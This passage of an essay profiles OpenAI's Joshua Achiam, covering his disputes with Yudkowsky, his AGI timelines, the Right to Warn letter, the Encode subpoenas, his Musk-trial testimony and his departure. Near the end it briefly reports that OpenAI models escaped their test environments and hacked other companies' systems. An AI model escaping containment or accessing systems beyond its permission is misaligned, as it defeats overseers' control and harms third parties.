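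This order of work makes sense, but it doesn't fully answer Achiam. Keeping people in control already requires some idea of which influences leave them free to make their own choices, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI systems regularly.

Achiam acknowledged when the field improved. In December 2022 he joked that almost nobody in it was saying they should write a specification of how AI ought to behave. A year later he posted that alignment researchers were now discussing the idea and that he was "bullish on this."

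### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

Achiam's harshest posts were about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international agreement to stop large AI training runs, with airstrikes on rogue data centers if necessary. Achiam wrote on 29 March that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point," and that his "calls for extreme violence" had no place in AI safety. He also said that Yudkowsky could not claim to have founded a field he did not work in and had been wrong in almost all his technical predictions.

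Richard Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, told Achiam that he was treating a policy for governments as a call for individuals to act. Ngo argued that supporting a treaty is no more an endorsement of violence than supporting a law is, even though everyone who wants the police to arrest criminals accepts some use of force. He warned that Achiam was spreading the idea they both wanted to prevent. Achiam denied that he had misunderstood. He objected to telling people that AI developers were going to kill their children and that violence to stop them was acceptable.

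Ngo was right about what Yudkowsky had proposed. It was reasonable for Achiam to worry about how a frightened reader might take it, but he had accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence against researchers, or something very close to that. Mowshowitz went too far in the other direction by saying that every treaty works this way. Yudkowsky's proposal also covered countries that had not signed the agreement, including ones with nuclear weapons, and governments don't normally enforce treaties by bombing countries that haven't signed them.

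Mowshowitz asked two AI models to rate Yudkowsky's predictions, and both leaned towards "mostly true." This is weak evidence, because one of the models also rated Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, "mostly true" when a reader asked it the same question about him.

### Timelines

In November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Achiam wrote that other people's "claimed timelines and probabilities" were "way, way out of connection to reality." He was mainly criticizing people who expected both AGI and a catastrophe in less than ten years. In the thread that Krueger answered, Achiam himself expected AGI within two decades and guessed that researchers had roughly one more decade of work to do.

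By October 2025 he was talking at OpenAI's online forum about "AGI within a few years" and saying AI research tends to move faster than people expect. In his February 2026 talk he said existing systems were already "pretty close" to what people would once have called AGI. He thought that within a couple of years people would look back and see that AI had crossed the threshold. Part of his evidence was METR's measurement of the longest tasks AI models could complete about half the time, which had reached roughly five to ten hours of work and were doubling in length about every seven months. According to its description, the podcast *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* that August (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) included a discussion of his belief that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it.

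By Achiam's later account, the people he had criticized in 2022 were more accurate about timing than he had acknowledged. They could still be wrong about doom, since AGI could arrive quickly and kill nobody. But one of the best reasons for such a low estimate of the risk up to 2032 was that AGI might not exist for most of those years, and Achiam had stopped believing that. In February 2026 he called the risks "quite substantial" but didn't give a new number.

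### What this meant for worried staff

Achiam would have found it hard to look after OpenAI's culture without the trust of worried safety researchers, though Altman never said that keeping their trust was part of the job. Achiam's advantages were that he had worked on safety for years, knew the arguments, and was, as he put it in 2022, an "overly charitable half-insider" among the people who made them. Many of the complaints in 2024 also had little to do with the probability of extinction. Someone who thought the risk was tiny could still have argued for longer tests or fairer exit terms.

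Achiam's explanation for the disagreement was a bigger problem than the disagreement itself. In the November 2022 thread, he wrote that a culture shaped by anxiety was inflating people's estimates and that the community socially punished those who pushed back. There may be some truth in this. But a researcher who put the chance of AGI deliberately killing everyone at 10% could find out in a few minutes that the new Head of Mission Alignment had called such estimates unclear thinking and linked them to anxiety, and might well have taken a concern to someone else or not raised it at all.

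Mowshowitz similarly feared that Achiam's views might shut out the people with the strongest concerns. But the two had been in contact between the original mistakes and the published correction, and Mowshowitz came away optimistic that they could keep talking productively.

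## What Achiam said about departing colleagues and OpenAI's critics

Months before Altman put him in charge of OpenAI's culture, Achiam argued in public with former colleagues about what employees could reveal when they thought the company was being unsafe. After he took the job, he criticized OpenAI himself at least once.

### The Right to Warn letter

When the Right to Warn letter came out in June 2024, Achiam told its signatories that they were "making a serious error." He agreed that whistleblowers needed some kind of protection and that people had to be able to publicly discuss the risk from AGI. Mowshowitz collected Achiam's posts and several replies in *OpenAI #8* (2024).

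Achiam objected to the signatories' fourth demand, that companies not punish staff who published confidential information after other processes had failed. He said this would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they thought they should, which he called "obviously crazy" because leaking a leading AI company's secrets could itself be dangerous. He thought the signatories should have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

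"Carte blanche" was an exaggeration, because the signatories had accepted limits. But they also wrote that staff should stay free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, and OpenAI had only an internal hotline. Achiam had reason to worry that if OpenAI accepted the demand that June, its employees could go public immediately and each decide what was necessary.

He also argued that the letter would damage trust inside AI companies. He said that staff had always been free to worry about AGI in public, and that their leaders had supported this as long as nobody shared company secrets. But he argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers threatened to block a launch, or criticize it afterwards, whenever they felt morally obliged to.

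Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues there had asked her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch but trusting her to be reasonable. Achiam's warning had covered both leaks and attempts to stop a launch from the inside. Askell's example is relevant to the second, though it doesn't show that companies would tolerate leaks. Mowshowitz answered that anyone who believes a launch is unsafe has a duty to try to stop it, at least in internal discussions.

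Achiam's claim that staff could speak freely is also open to doubt. People who feel free to say that AI might be catastrophic may not feel free to say that their employer is handling it badly. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and worked at METR, wrote that many researchers at AI companies, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticisms of the companies beyond a few people they trusted. Confidentiality agreements ruled out any criticism based on what they had seen at work, and companies also had informal ways to make life harder for critics or their colleagues.

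If Aschenbrenner's account of his firing is accurate, it also shows that OpenAI had more than the one red line Achiam described. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's main official reason was a leak, but Aschenbrenner said it also complained that he had told people outside the company, including a think tank, that AGI would probably become a government project.

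Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave the best argument for the fourth demand. He thought that OpenAI had written a good framework for testing dangerous capabilities, but that the staff who carried it out might not get enough time to do it properly. In that case, they could complain only to OpenAI, and the public could not find out that the company had broken its commitment. The proof would often be confidential, so Achiam's narrower version of the letter would not have helped.

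Mowshowitz supported the first three demands but agreed with Achiam that the fourth went too far. He suggested that companies could at least promise not to sue or blacklist people who raised the alarm, even if they might still fire them. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it would make speaking out less risky without removing all the risk.

### The end of the AGI Readiness team

In October 2024, within a month of Achiam's appointment, Miles Brundage resigned after six years at OpenAI. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team when he left. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports his view that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

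Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much." He had also told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He did not say that they had failed to listen, though some readers inferred it. His farewell was friendly. OpenAI had offered to support his new work, and he told colleagues that the company needed people who cared about the mission.

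The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage wrote that he was "working closely" with Achiam to transfer some projects to the mission alignment team. He did not say which ones, but the transfer is the clearest direct link between Achiam's post and the work of the departing safety staff.

Three more colleagues soon left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, said she could pursue the mission better from outside now that he and the team were gone. Richard Ngo, who had argued with Achiam about Yudkowsky, said unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. Steven Adler left in November and explained in January 2025 that the pace of AI development frightened him.

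Brundage also told his colleagues that people usually overestimate how bad the consequences of raising concerns will be, and that they had an obligation to speak up. Achiam spoke up a year later, and he thought the consequences might be serious.

### The subpoenas

The dispute that prompted his comments involved Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had criticized OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill that required leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose.

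In early August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena (a legal demand for documents) on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before telling the full story on X on 10 October. He said a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill, including those with California legislators and former OpenAI employees.

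Calvin believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Encode refused to hand over the messages, and OpenAI did not reply. Calvin also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI had asked the governor's office to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice.

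Kwon, the chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas the same day. He called them a routine step in litigation and said it was odd for a safety group with undisclosed funding to side with Musk. He also said OpenAI had only suggested ways to bring SB 53 into line with other rules and had not opposed it. According to the law firm, the process server had phoned Calvin in advance, so the visit should not have surprised him.

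Kwon also published the subpoena's nine requests, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15* (2025). Most concerned Musk or Meta, but one was for all of Encode's funding sources, another for everything Calvin had about OpenAI's governance, and a third for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI." Calvin had therefore described the demand accurately. Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate. That may explain the word "all," but it doesn't explain very well why OpenAI wanted messages about a bill that had no connection to Musk.

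Besides Encode, OpenAI also targeted the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Tyler Johnston, who runs it, said that the company had demanded every document he had about its governance and investors, although his group had played no part in the lawsuit. Kwon said that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who was funding it.

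Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, thought Kwon's explanation was wrong. He knew of three nonprofits besides Encode that had received subpoenas without filing a brief in the Musk case. All four had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans. Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of these groups against the restructuring, but the pattern he described fits poorly with Kwon's claim that Encode had simply inserted itself into a lawsuit.

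The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure that was any better. Mowshowitz said he would have been fairly forgiving if Kwon had apologized for overzealous lawyers, but Kwon had defended what they did.

### Achiam's reply

Achiam responded to Calvin on X the same day. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career." He commended Calvin for speaking up and avoided taking a position on SB 53 beyond saying that whistleblower protections were important. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but thought the company could fight him with what was already public. He said it should not be doing things "that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous ..."

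He explained that he was saying this publicly as "my pushback," because he thought an organization comes to misuse power through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges.

The thread also contains Achiam's best-documented praise for a departed colleague, Kokotajlo. Achiam called the dispute over exit agreements OpenAI's most significant crisis and said Kokotajlo had been "genuinely heroic" in it, although they disagreed about many other things. The praise is consistent with what Achiam had said about the Right to Warn letter, because Kokotajlo had given up his equity to be able to criticize the company and, as Mowshowitz had pointed out at the time, had done so without revealing confidential information.

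Achiam was more generous to OpenAI than Kokotajlo had been. He said he had been reassured in 2024 to see everyone "snapping into action to do the right thing." Kokotajlo had also welcomed the correction, but he worried that OpenAI had used the agreements for so long and had acted only under public pressure.

Most responses to the thread were warm. Mowshowitz said people owed Achiam "a large debt of gratitude" and disagreed with those who thought he deserved no credit for doing his duty. He did not think Achiam's sense of being at risk reflected badly on OpenAI, since companies can reasonably expect employees not to criticize them publicly without permission. Others doubted anything would change while Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, ran OpenAI's global affairs.

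The thread is the best evidence that Achiam was willing to challenge his employer, but it also suggests that his title gave him little power over problems like this one. He said he had lately been describing his role as "something like a 'public advocate'," which is not how Altman or OpenAI had described it, and he stressed that the views were his own. Adler guessed that almost nobody at OpenAI had known about the tactics. If Achiam didn't know either, OpenAI had sent sweeping legal demands to its critics without consulting the person responsible for keeping its conduct in line with its mission.

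Kwon did not change his position. He had written in his first response to Calvin that the period for gathering evidence in the case had closed, "and that's that," and in a later post he also defended the Midas Project subpoena. Achiam still supported the company. At OpenAI's online forum three weeks later, he said that critics were wrong to think it insincere, much as he had written in his thread that OpenAI wanted "to do the right thing always." He may well have been right about most of his colleagues' intentions, but OpenAI had still issued the subpoenas.

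OpenAI kept Achiam on after the thread. About four months later, it disbanded his team and made him Chief Futurist, but there is no evidence that the thread was the reason.

### Testifying against Musk

Achiam testified in the Musk lawsuit on 13 May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that his testimony was mostly about an all-staff meeting in 2018, when Musk was stepping down from OpenAI's board. Musk told the 50 or 60 employees there that Tesla was going to do more AI work and might recruit the same engineers as OpenAI. According to Achiam, Musk also said OpenAI was not catching up with Google's DeepMind quickly enough, and that he wanted to go his own way and move faster.

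Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race. Achiam told Musk that racing to build AGI was unsafe because people knew so little about it, and that they should make sure it was safe first. Achiam said Musk got defensive and called him a "jackass." At the next all-staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

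Achiam went on to praise Altman and Brockman and said that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety. Under cross-examination, he confirmed that he had held equity in the company worth more than $10 million. That gave him a financial interest in the case, because Musk wanted the judge to remove both men and unwind some of OpenAI's past deals. This is a good reason to be cautious about his praise, but a weaker reason to doubt the story about the meeting, which dozens of people had attended.

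The story is better evidence about OpenAI in 2018 than about OpenAI at the time of the trial. Achiam's colleagues had rewarded him for challenging someone as powerful as Musk about safety, though it probably helped that Musk was leaving. Seven years later, when Achiam challenged OpenAI's own conduct, he thought doing so might end his career.

### Achiam's resignation and other departures

On 7 July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month, after almost nine years. Lü Qian (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Achiam gave no specific reason and said he had been thinking about leaving for a long time. He wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of what AI could do, so it seemed possible to pursue the mission outside a leading AI lab. He still believed that humanity could reach a peaceful and very prosperous future.

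Lü presented Achiam's exit as another typical case of OpenAI losing its safety staff. That is a fair description of who was leaving, but unlike Leike, Achiam did not accuse the company of neglecting safety. This doesn't prove that he had no complaints, because people often leave politely. Lü also wrote that Achiam lost the power to review products before launch by becoming Chief Futurist. This is probably a mistake, because neither Altman nor OpenAI had described him as having that power.

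Achiam also sent a final message when he left. Mowshowitz described it in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) only as "Never stop," which is probably a reference to the trophy.

Several other people who had worked on safety left at around the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in mid-August after less than a year, and Heidecke had also left by then. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, had left at the end of 2025 and then joined Anthropic.

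Axios did not give individual reasons for the summer exits. It linked the wider turnover, which included the chief revenue officer, to changes in strategy before OpenAI sold shares to the public. One source called the turnover a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. But the safety exits also came during what WIRED described as a messy reorganization of the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models, just after those models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

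These names show that safety staff kept leaving after Achiam's appointment, but not whether they left more slowly than before. Even a clear slowdown would be hard to interpret, because Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the people working on AGI safety had left before Achiam started.
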